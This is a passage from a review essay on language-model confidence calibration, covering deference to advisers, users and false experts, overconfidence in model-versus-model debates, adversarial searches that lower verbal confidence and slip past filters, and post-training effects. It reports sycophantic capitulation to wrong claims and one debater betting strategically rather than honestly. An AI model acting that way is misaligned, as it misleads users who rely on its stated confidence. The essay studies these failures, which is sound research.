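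Kumaran and colleagues argue that Gemma gives opposing advice too much weight whether its answer is hidden or visible, and that its attachment to a visible answer masks this. They estimate that its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the ratio was 2.0 after they subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it. For agreeing advice the ratio was only 1.095. The subtraction assumes that a visible answer adds the same amount of confidence with or without opposition. In the table it adds 21 points when there is no advice and 39 when the advice disagrees, so the 2.0 is rough. The ratio also becomes unstable when the ideal change is small, and the ideal change is zero when the adviser is no more accurate than a coin toss.

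Gemma seems to stick with an answer specifically when it is presented as its own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma departed from it 33.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the 31.3 per cent when the answer was hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect, because on the trivial task of deciding which of two numbers is even, Gemma rejected a wrong answer falsely presented as its own 74.5 per cent of the time.

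GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice and favoured its own answers when it could see them, while DeepSeek 7B couldn't follow the advice at all. The comparison assumes the stated accuracy was correct, though Gemma had no evidence for it beyond the prompt. The adviser was another model, so deference to a user can't explain these results.

### An opinion from the user

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to distinguish that deference from a reasonable response to someone's opinion. They asked models to forecast how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral and predict whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. Each model estimated a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion attributed to a named third person, then with the same opinion attributed to the user.

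Their *descriptive* metric is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The fall from 80 to 67 per cent in the earlier example is a change of −0.69. These are the average shifts towards the opinion when the model gave one direct estimate:

| Model | Third person's opinion | Further shift if the opinion is the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
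| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

(The first two columns should add up to the third, but for Phi-4 they clearly don't.)

How far a model should move depends on how reliable the source is, so a large shift isn't necessarily excessive. On a yes/no question, a shift of 0.40 in log-odds is the correct response to someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, and 1.16 is correct for someone who is right 76 per cent of the time. It is harder to defend Llama 3.2 3B giving a good deal of weight to the user but none to a named third person, when nothing in the prompt suggested that the user was better informed. GPT-4o-mini treated the two much more alike.

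The *normative* metric tests whether a model's probabilities fit together. The model estimates how likely an outcome X is, how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model ought to assign to X after seeing E:

$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

The error is the root mean square difference between this figure and the probability the model states. It can be computed without knowing the right answers, so it works for moral questions, but like the martingale test, it measures coherence rather than calibration.

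All six models were incoherent before the user gave an opinion, with errors ranging from 20 points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed these errors by only −3 to +6 points.

Atwell and colleagues separated *over-updating*, where the model's probability was already above the Bayesian figure, from *under-updating*, where it was below. When the user's opinion pushed GPT-4o-mini's probability up in over-updating cases, its error rose by 9.7 points. Only the size of that rise is informative, because raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error. In under-updating cases, the upward push reduced the error by 10.4 points, which the researchers regard as accidental rather than as better reasoning.

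This metric can't show whether a model overreacts to a user, because its Bayesian figure reflects E but not the user's opinion. If the figure were 80 per cent and an informed critic's objection justified lowering the model's confidence to 67 per cent, the metric would count that correct drop as 13 points of error.

### Correcting the starting point

Atwell and colleagues also tried to reduce the incoherence. Their recalibration uses graded outcomes to correct the model's initial probability, then scales its later odds by the same factor as the initial odds. If a model's initial probability is 80 per cent but should be 60, the correction lowers its odds from 4 to 1.5. A later estimate of 67 per cent, with odds of 2, becomes 43 per cent, with odds of 0.75, so the evidence still halves the odds.

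This reduced the average error, whereas correcting the initial probability alone increased it. But it can't make a model respond less strongly to evidence. The method multiplies the model's odds and the Bayesian odds by the same factor, so if the model's odds were double the Bayesian odds, they still are. The error in percentage points can fall because doubling the odds changes a probability less near 0 or 100 per cent than near the middle. The shifts towards the user's opinion also barely changed, going from 0.398 to 0.402 for GPT-4o-mini.

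BayesSFT fine-tunes a model on its own estimates that came closest to the Bayesian figure, while BayesDPO trains it to prefer the more Bayesian estimate in each pair. Both reduced the error of Llama 3.2 1B. With direct estimates, BayesSFT cut the extra shift for a user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model treated the two more equally largely because it gave more weight to the third person's opinion. With five sampled estimates per question, BayesSFT raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34.

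The training target is also questionable. BayesSFT trains the model to give the same probability whether or not the prompt contains an opinion, so a model that learned this perfectly would ignore the opinions of informed users as well as uninformed ones.

### Right and wrong suggestions

Sicilia and colleagues varied how often the user was right. In one set of tests, models forecast how a conversation would end while the user suggested an answer. These are the percentages of correct forecasts:

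| Model | No suggestion | User always wrong | User right 75% of the time | User always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 93.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.6 | 11.4 | 73.5 | 92.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57.6 | 19.1 | 70.2 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 55.3 | 34.3 | 63.0 | 73.3 |

Under the switching rule above, models that are right little more than half the time should generally follow a user who is right three times in four. Llama and Mistral did so and were almost as accurate as the user. Qwen2 resisted more, which lowered its accuracy with this user but helped it avoid many errors with the user who was always wrong. Each prompt stood alone, so the models couldn't learn which kind of user they had.

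Some prompts included a statement that the user was about 20 or 80 per cent sure of being correct. On a yes/no forecast, someone who is 20 per cent sure of "yes" should be 80 per cent sure of "no", so a wrong suggestion made with 20 per cent confidence would have pushed the models towards the right answer if they had taken the figure literally. Instead, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 55.3 to 37.9 per cent, and Llama's from 61.9 to 14.4. This is overreaction, though the statement is oddly phrased and the models may have read it as mild support for the suggestion.

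The Brier scores seem to contradict these results. Sicilia and colleagues applied Platt scaling to sequence likelihood, refitting it for each mix of users. The Brier score improved from 0.286 to 0.186 when every suggestion was wrong, and from 0.276 to 0.142 when every suggestion was right. They conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

Most of the improvement probably comes from the answers becoming easier to predict. Average accuracy across the four models fell from 56 to 20 per cent when the user was always wrong. A constant forecast equal to the average accuracy a scores a(1 − a), so its score would have improved from about 0.25 to 0.16. An appendix to the paper gives essentially this explanation. The refitting matters too, since a curve fitted only to ordinary conversations might still have given a confidence near 56 per cent when only 20 per cent of the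 answers were right.

The paper's fix, SyRoUP, adds the type of suggestion to Platt scaling, so that a hesitant user, a confident user and no suggestion each get their own curve. This raised the Brier skill score of sequence likelihood from −0.6 to 5.0 per cent when users' stated confidence matched how often they were right, but only from −0.1 to 0.2 per cent when it didn't. SyRoUP would therefore lose much of its benefit against a persuader who claims to be 80 per cent sure of a falsehood.

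Users would have trouble correcting for the effect of their suggestions. Annotators found that only 1.5 per cent of Qwen2's explanations mentioned that the answer depended on a user's suggestion.

### One false claim from an expert

Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, in *PARROT*, a benchmark from the 2026 MLSys conference, put a single false claim to 22 models. They asked 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, once normally and once with a message from a supposed expert, such as a physician with years of clinical practice, who confidently endorses a wrong option. This is what happened to some of the models, with changes in confidence in percentage points:

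| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switched to the false answer | Confidence in right answer | Confidence in false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.0% | 3.5% | 76% | −33 | +65 |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 18.4% | 71% | −51 | +69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80.6% | 50.2% | 38% | −17 | +31 |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 70.5% | 8% | −5 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 83.3% | 7% | not available | not available |
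| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 76.0% | 4% | −1 | +2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 1% | unclear | unclear |

The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether confidence data existed for GPT-5. The "follow rates" that Çelebi and colleagues emphasise, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 3.6 per cent for GPT-5, are higher than the rates in the switching column because they include questions on which the model had already chosen the false answer unaided. The switching column is calculated from their counts and excludes those questions.

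A model that believed the expert would have good reason to switch quite often. Suppose it is 87 per cent confident in its answer, GPT-4's average when correct, and considers the other three options equally likely. If such experts are right nine times in ten and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the model's confidence should rise to 55 per cent in the expert's answer and fall to 41 per cent in its own. GPT-4's average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95 per cent. Starting from 87 per cent, a model would be justified in moving that far only if such experts were right more than 99 per cent of the time. These averages don't show how confidence varied between questions, but GPT-4 appears to have overreacted even if it was right to trust the expert.

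GPT-4.1's confidence fell by only one point on average. Even a claim from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time should lower a confidence of 78 per cent to about 62. The expected average fall could be smaller if GPT-4.1 was almost certain on most questions, but the result suggests that it gave the claim very little weight. That may be sensible, since anyone can claim to be a physician. It would be an underreaction if people who make such claims in real conversations are often right. Çelebi and colleagues can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every expert in their test is wrong.

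Susceptibility varied by subject, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. GPT-4 followed the false claim on 98 per cent of questions about global facts and 43 per cent of questions in elementary mathematics, where a model can check the answer itself. GPT-5's rates were 9 and 0 per cent, respectively.

The paper reports that GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.102 to 0.044 on the 698 questions where it switched from a right answer to the false one. But every answer after the claim was wrong, so an ECE of 0.044 would require an average confidence of about 4 per cent. GPT-4's confidence was near 95 per cent, so the true ECE must be about 0.95. The calculation seems to have counted whichever answer the model gave as correct, and the paper warns that the lower figure doesn't mean better calibration.

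### Does training for approval cause it?

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may overweight opposing advice because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them towards replies that people prefer. Çelebi and colleagues, summarising work by Sharma and colleagues, report that matching the user's beliefs made it about 6 per cent more likely that people would prefer a reply. A model trained this way could learn to give way when a user disagrees, regardless of how informative the disagreement is. Its confidence would then depend partly on what the user believes, and it would become miscalibrated whenever the user was wrong.

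But Kumaran and colleagues also point out that ordinary sycophancy should make models overweight agreement too, and Gemma gave agreement about the right weight. In a small comparison of Qwen3.5 models before and after assistant training, Çelebi and colleagues found that training reduced how often the models followed false claims by 13 percentage points for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 27 points for the 2-billion-parameter model. The comparison covers all of that training, so one stage could still have increased sycophancy while others reduced it.

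### Objections that prompt a second look

Bayes' rule assumes that the model has already used everything it knows, but an objection can also lead the model to find a mistake in its reasoning. When Huang and Zhang's contradictory user prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo its arithmetic, the model gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. A large change in confidence after such a check need not be an overreaction, even if the user's opinion gave no evidence about the answer. The 67 per cent in the opening example is the right figure for a model whose only new evidence is the objection.

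A persuader who supplies arguments gives the model more to check, but can also mislead it. GPT-4o withstood most single false claims from experts, but under sustained misleading persuasion, Tan and colleagues measured its accuracy at 27.32 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Because the two tests used different questions, the gap isn't all due to persistence. Arguments can justify some loss of confidence, but losing this many answers to false arguments suggests that the model overreacts.

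Tan and colleagues trained models on examples of both misleading and corrective persuasion, to teach them when to accept persuasion as well as when to resist it. On safety questions, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21 to 76.54 per cent. It also made the model more receptive to corrections, which training only on resistance did not.

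## Debates in which both sides expect to win

Most of the experiments so far needed questions with known answers to show that a model was overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did not need such questions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, because they had language models debate each other and asked each side to estimate its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should sum to 100 per cent, whatever the topic.

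Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, held 60 debates on six policy motions, such as whether voters should be able to recall US state governors. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. After writing each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained why. It could read both sides' speeches from earlier rounds but not its opponent's speech from the current round, so it placed its first bet before seeing any opposing argument.

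### What a pair of ratings can show

Suppose model A rates its chance of winning at 85 per cent and model B rates its own at 80, a total of 165 per cent. If A wins, the Brier score of the two ratings is (0.15² + 0.80²)/2, or 0.331. If B wins, it is (0.85² + 0.20²)/2, or 0.381. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 the models would have received if each had given 50 per cent, but they don't show which model was overconfident. If A wins 85 per cent of such debates, A is calibrated and B's rating is 65 points too high.

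The paper calls it mathematically impossible for both sides to be this confident. It would be irrational if both had the same information, but each model has seen its own latest speech and not its opponent's. In this invented example, three situations are equally common and both models are perfectly calibrated:

| Situation | A's rating | B's rating | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write a strong speech | 75% | 75% | Each side half the time |
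| Only A does | 75% | 0% | A |
| Only B does | 0% | 75% | B |

Consider three equally common situations. A says 75 per cent in the first two, and wins half the debates in the first and all of them in the second, which is 75 per cent overall. B says 75 per cent in the first and third, and wins half the debates in the first and all of them in the third. Both are calibrated when they say 75 per cent, yet they both say it in a third of the debates. This is the largest share possible for calibrated debaters. When both sides say 75 per cent or more, one of them loses, and each such loss has to be balanced by at least three wins at that level of confidence. One of those wins comes from the same debate, so at least two must come from debates in which only one side was that confident.

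Averaging the debaters' ratings of their own chances of winning gives a stricter test of calibration. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so calibrated ratings must average 50 per cent over both sides across all debates, whatever each side knows. Any excess over 50 per cent is a lower bound on the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Higher after every round

These are the average ratings in the main experiment and three variations, in per cent:

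| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates with both sides above 75 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 |
| Copies told their chance is 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3 |

When different models debated, their closing ratings had an ECE of at least 33 points. Both sides put their chances above 50 per cent in all 60 debates, and above 75 per cent nearly twice as often as calibrated debaters could. When copies of one model debated, both sides put their chances above 75 per cent in 35 per cent of debates (last column), which is only just more often than calibrated debaters could, but their average rating of 75.2 still rules out calibration.

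Prasad and Nguyen argue that opposing arguments should have reduced the models' confidence. This is right for models that start at 73 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, their average confidence across both sides should have stayed there, because a speech that lowers one side's chances of winning raises the other's by the same amount. An average that rises in every round fails the martingale test described earlier.

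Not every model followed the pattern. Against other models, Gemma 3 27B rose from 67.5 to 88.3 per cent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 65.4 to 64.0.

### Debating a copy

A model that debates a copy of itself must win exactly half the time, so an average rating above 50 per cent indicates overconfidence. Closing ratings averaged 88.4 per cent for QwQ-32B and 61.7 per cent for DeepSeek's chat model. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 48.8 per cent, although its individual ratings varied widely.

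Prasad and Nguyen had already told the models that their opponent was an identical copy with the same competence, so the models could have worked out that their chance of winning was 50 per cent. When the researchers added that figure to the prompt, the average opening rating fell from 64.1 to 50.0. They call this "precise calibration", but ratings varied by model, from 36.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

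The average then rose to 57.1 by the end. About half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which started well below 50 and finished above it. The other eight models rose from an average of 52.6 to 56.9, though two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, began and ended at about 50. Even so, both copies finished above 50 per cent in 37 of the 60 debates.

Two other prompts reduced the rise in confidence but did not eliminate the overconfidence. Copies that were falsely led to expect a highly skilled opponent still opened at 63.9 per cent and closed at 70.6. Models prompted to consider why their opponent might win, as well as why they might, opened at an average of 67.0 and closed at 70.1. This second prompt cut the rise from 11 points to 3, but the models were still 20 points too confident.

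Ratings were quite different in a smaller run of 28 debates with a fourth round, rising from 49.7 to 58.6 per cent. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low start to the five models they used, but the same five had opened at an average of 72.7 per cent against other models in the main experiment, so something else in the procedure must have differed.

### Bets, reasons and judges

A model's bet may not reflect how likely it thinks it is to win. The paper describes a rule under which the winner receives both bets and the loser forfeits its own. If the winner's own bet counts as profit, a model that thinks it has a 51 per cent chance of winning should bet the full 100. If that bet is merely returned, the best bet is zero. Under the Brier score, a model does best by reporting the probability it believes.

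At least one debater bet strategically. It predicted that its copy would bet high and chose to "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend". To check how common this was, Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each bet with the private reasoning behind it. In debates between different models, it classified 94.4 per cent of the bets as matching the reasoning and only 3.1 per cent as too high. In debates between copies of the same model, it classified 11.6 per cent as too high. Strategic betting therefore seems to explain little of the overconfidence in debates between different models, where the ratings were highest. The check is rough, because only 39 per cent of the explanations in those debates contained a number.

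Showing the bets to both sides barely changed the averages, although it produced slightly more mismatches when the private reasoning contained a number. The prompt for this condition is uncertain, because the main text describes the 50 per cent chance as only implied, while an appendix prints a prompt that states it. If the appendix is right, the sentence stating the chance lowered opening bets to 50 per cent when they were private but not when they were public.

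The winner also depends on the judges. Prasad and Nguyen used six AI judges, who were unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates and gave 71.7 per cent of the wins to the side opposing the motion. The paper's main findings don't rely on these verdicts. Poor judging doesn't explain the miscalibration, because calibrated ratings would average 50 per cent even if the judges picked winners at random. A debater who knew about the judges' bias should have put its chance of winning at about 72 per cent when opposing a motion and 28 per cent when proposing one. But without reliable verdicts, the debates between different models can't show how much each model contributed to the error.

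### Playing the advocate

A harder objection is that the models may have been playing a role. They didn't choose their sides, and the speech templates required them to argue that they were ahead. The rebuttal template included the heading "Why We Prevail", and the closing template required a clear reason to vote for the model's side. A model that has just written this may simply keep arguing for its side when it rates its chances. The experiment didn't include an obvious control, which would be to give the same speeches to a fresh copy of the model with no side to defend and ask it who will win.

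Having to argue for an assigned side can change what people sincerely believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions that assign sides at random. The researchers asked debaters how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the other debates on it, so that faith in their own skill wouldn't affect their answers. They paid for accuracy under a rule similar to the Brier score. Before they began to speak, debaters had already become more confident in the position they had to defend, and raising the prize tenfold made no statistically significant difference.

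This effect stayed about the same size over the hour of debate that followed, but the language models' ratings rose by about 10 points while they debated. The two studies measure different things, because the models rated their own debate and so could also have overrated their skill.

Models may also favour their own text, as Gemma did in the city experiment. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this on six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using four-option questions. They presented each option in turn as the answer, either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's reply.

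Exactly one of the four options is correct, so their ratings should also sum to 100. Presenting the answers as the model's own added about 72 points to a total that shouldn't have changed. Nobody had asked these models to win an argument, so this kind of overconfidence can occur without arguing for a side, though doing so may have added to it in the debates.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) recorded which position each model preferred before the debate and had models argue both sides, which suggests a way to separate a model's views from its role. Collecting confidence ratings with this design would show whether a model's confidence rises as much when it defends the position it didn't prefer.

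### Why opposition didn't lower confidence

In the city experiment, criticism usually lowered Gemma's confidence, whereas confidence rose in the debates. Several differences could explain this. A debater's opponent has to disagree, so only the quality of the arguments should affect the debater's confidence. The debater also answers every objection at length, and its own speeches remain in its context. It rates its chance of convincing a judge, while Gemma rated its confidence that an answer was correct. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time.

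### Winning and being right

A debater can reasonably expect to win with a false claim or lose with a true one, so the policy debates can't show how confidence relates to truth. In other studies, models discuss questions with known answers, usually to find the right answer together, and their agreement can then be evidence that the answer is right. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and became much more confident in the answer they finally agreed on. Some of that increase was justified, since in 577 cases the discussion corrected a wrong first answer that a model had given with more than 90 per cent confidence. The models were also under instructions to be confident.

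*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that stated confidence rose by 10.5 points during discussions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 5.5 points in those that ended in a right one. A justified rise should be larger for right answers. The discussions that ended in a wrong answer finished near 90 per cent confidence, only modestly below the others.

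Some of this would happen without any discussion, because models also become more confident when they revise their work alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes that comparison. These are the differences in mean confidence between right and wrong answers, in percentage points, on a hard set of general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Revising alone | Debating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.2 | 1.4 |
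| Llama | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Ministral | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Confidence predicted correctness poorly in both conditions, and more poorly after debate. On hard arithmetic problems, debating copies of Ministral reported 98.1 per cent confidence but were right 14.4 per cent of the time.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports slightly better results for debate. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second. But second-round confidence correlated much more strongly with first-round confidence (0.69) than with correctness (0.10). Answers with at least 90 per cent confidence were right about 58 per cent of the time, less often than those with 60 to 70 per cent confidence. The two studies can both be right, since one compares debate with solitary revision and the other compares two rounds of debate.

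### Newer models

All ten models in the policy debates date from early 2025 or before, and there appears to be no published replication with models from 2026. The nearest equivalent is *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set each other programming puzzles and lose a point if their own solution is wrong. A program can check the solutions, so no judge is needed. On average, models gave wrong solutions to their own puzzles 28.2 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so 51.2 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended instead to set puzzles that were too easy, and its opponents solved 82 per cent of them. Failing one's own puzzle may indicate overconfidence, but some failures were arithmetic slips, and the models didn't state their chances of success.

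*AgentTime* (2026) collected self-assessments from models working without an opponent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points, and gave themselves high marks even on tasks they had failed. Newer models can therefore still be very overconfident about their own work, but testing whether opposition makes them more overconfident would require new debates.

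## Optimising against confidence in attacks and in training

A persuader who argues with a model usually wants it to change its answer, and any damage to its confidence is a side effect. A program can instead search directly for inputs that change the model's confidence. Training is also a search, because it adjusts the model to increase a reward, which may depend on approval, correctness or calibration. Goodhart's law applies to both, but the effect on calibration depends on exactly what is optimised.

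### Searching for low confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, wrote programs that look for small changes to a prompt x that lower the model's verbal confidence C as far as possible. For a changed prompt x′, the problem is

$$\min_{x'}\; C(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') > \tau$$

Sim is a similarity score, and its threshold τ was normally 0.8. Some of the programs changed the wording of individual questions, for example with synonyms or typos. Others searched for a single string of words that would lower confidence on many questions when added to the model's standing instructions.

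The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 200 questions each from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medicine) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning). Two of the rewording programs lowered average confidence by about 6 and 8 percentage points. In a smaller run on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the drops were between 4 and 7 points.

The paper's headline figures are much larger. It reports a drop of up to 30 per cent in average confidence and changes to as many as 100 per cent of the answers that were right at first. Both occurred together in one test of Llama 3 8B, where an added string lowered average confidence by 29.5 points. The averages over all question sets and ways of asking for confidence are more modest:

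| Words added to the instructions | Llama 3 8B: drop in confidence | Llama 3 8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: drop in confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
| Words found by the search | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |

The search caused most of the drop in Llama's confidence but not most of the changed answers, since random words changed nearly as many. In the test with the 29.5-point drop, random words changed 82 per cent of the right answers. The published percentages for that test are consistent only with 11 right answers out of 200 questions, so "100 per cent" would mean 11 answers, and random words also changed nine of those. Guessing would have produced more than 11 right answers, so something probably went wrong in reading or marking the answers.

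Rewording a question can also change its correct answer. Deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?" leaves most of the words in place, but a model that then changes its answer has not made an error. A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't rule out such cases.

### Lower confidence and calibration error

These attacks lower confidence, whereas the persuasion experiments mostly left models overconfident. An attack can therefore improve the calibration of an already overconfident model, provided that accuracy doesn't fall by as much as confidence.

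Obadinma and Zhu measured the ECE for the two larger models in an appendix. It rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o and in 10 of 24 for Llama 3 70B. The average change was about +1.5 points for GPT-4o and almost exactly zero for Llama. GPT-4o's worst case was a set of medical questions that it answered with step-by-step reasoning, where the ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.229. On StrategyQA the ECE usually fell. The attacks therefore lowered confidence fairly reliably but did not reliably harm calibration.

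This study did not include a search for inputs that raise confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that such attacks are possible but would have less room to work, because models already state high confidence. This is true on average, but the attacks would do harm by raising confidence in the minority of wrong answers that a model marks as doubtful. An increase from 60 to 95 per cent on those answers would hardly change the average, but it would remove the warning that a user needs.

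Verbal confidence also changed little when the question changed. As the researchers deleted more words from the questions, answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 per cent of its original level even with most of the words gone. Adding a phrase that told the model to be more or less confident produced very large shifts, so a persuader may not need an elaborate search to change a model's stated confidence.

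The defences were weak. Paraphrasing the prompt, or averaging over slightly altered copies of it, often changed confidence even without an attack. In one test, paraphrasing alone raised average confidence by 24.8 points. Filters for unnatural or suspicious text missed most of the successful attacks.

### What training for correctness does

A language model first learns to predict text (pre-training), and its developer then trains it to be a useful assistant (post-training). The usual historical example of how post-training can affect calibration is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The probabilities that the pre-trained model gave to the answer options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and post-training made their calibration clearly worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence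 of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so post-training can harm one confidence measure more than another.

Reasoning models go through a further kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it.

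Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also trained a second copy with a reward that includes calibration, which the last row shows. "New sets" are six question sets that neither copy trained on:

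| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New sets: accuracy | New sets: ECE | New sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose and closed part of the gap with confidence. On the new sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose. After training, the model seems to have been close to 100 per cent confident in every answer. Its Brier score, ECE and share of wrong answers on HotpotQA were all 0.37, and these three figures would be equal for a model that always reported 100 per cent confidence.

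Other studies also find rising confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B for correctness on mathematics raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, measured by PCE, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. This second result is less reliable than the first because it is based on only 30 problems.

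*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration. One reason may be that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows. When the researchers sampled many attempts at each problem, the model's probability for its final choice was nearly always high, so there were almost no attempts with moderate confidence to reinforce.

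### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Training for approval might do more harm than training for correctness, since users may approve of agreement even when they are wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested an extreme version, in which a user proposes a wrong answer to a TriviaQA question and asks whether the model agrees. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything in between, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". As a control, Sahoo trained another copy on the correct answers to the same 3,000 questions.

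Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, using the probabilities of the answer options:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

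The difference between the first and last rows has a p-value of 0.38, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 38 per cent of the time. Despite the paper's title, this is a null result. Sahoo acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant but still describes it as a consistent decline in calibration.

It also does not show that rewarding sycophancy is harmless, because the MMLU questions contained no user opinion or argument. A model could learn to agree with whatever a user proposes and still be just as well calibrated when the user proposes nothing. To detect this, Sahoo would have had to measure calibration on questions where the user states an answer, sometimes a right one and sometimes a wrong one.

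The training may also have failed to make the model sycophantic. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, so there was little agreement to reinforce. Sahoo takes a rise in the training loss as evidence that the model changed, but the rise doesn't show that the model agreed with users more often.

The program that awarded the points could also count a correction as agreement. It scored a reply as agreement if it mentioned the planted answer and contained none of nine phrases such as "wrong" or "actually". In one sample, the user proposed "Keanu Reaves" as the painter of two pictures, and the model replied that Keanu Reeves is an actor, not a painter. The published part of that reply contains none of the nine phrases. If the user had spelled the name correctly, the correction would have earned the full point for agreement.

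A larger test might find a small effect. Sahoo estimates that detecting an increase of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Based on the width of the intervals, it would take about 70,000 if the errors in the two ECE figures were independent. Asking both models the same questions should reduce that number.

Sahoo also recalibrated all three models using 200 graded answers. On the other 800 questions, the sycophantic model then had an ECE of 0.042 and the control had 0.037. Sahoo interprets the difference as lasting damage, but with 800 answers in 11 groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04. The original model, which had no extra training, had the highest ECE, at 0.060.

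### Why the ECE is a poor training target

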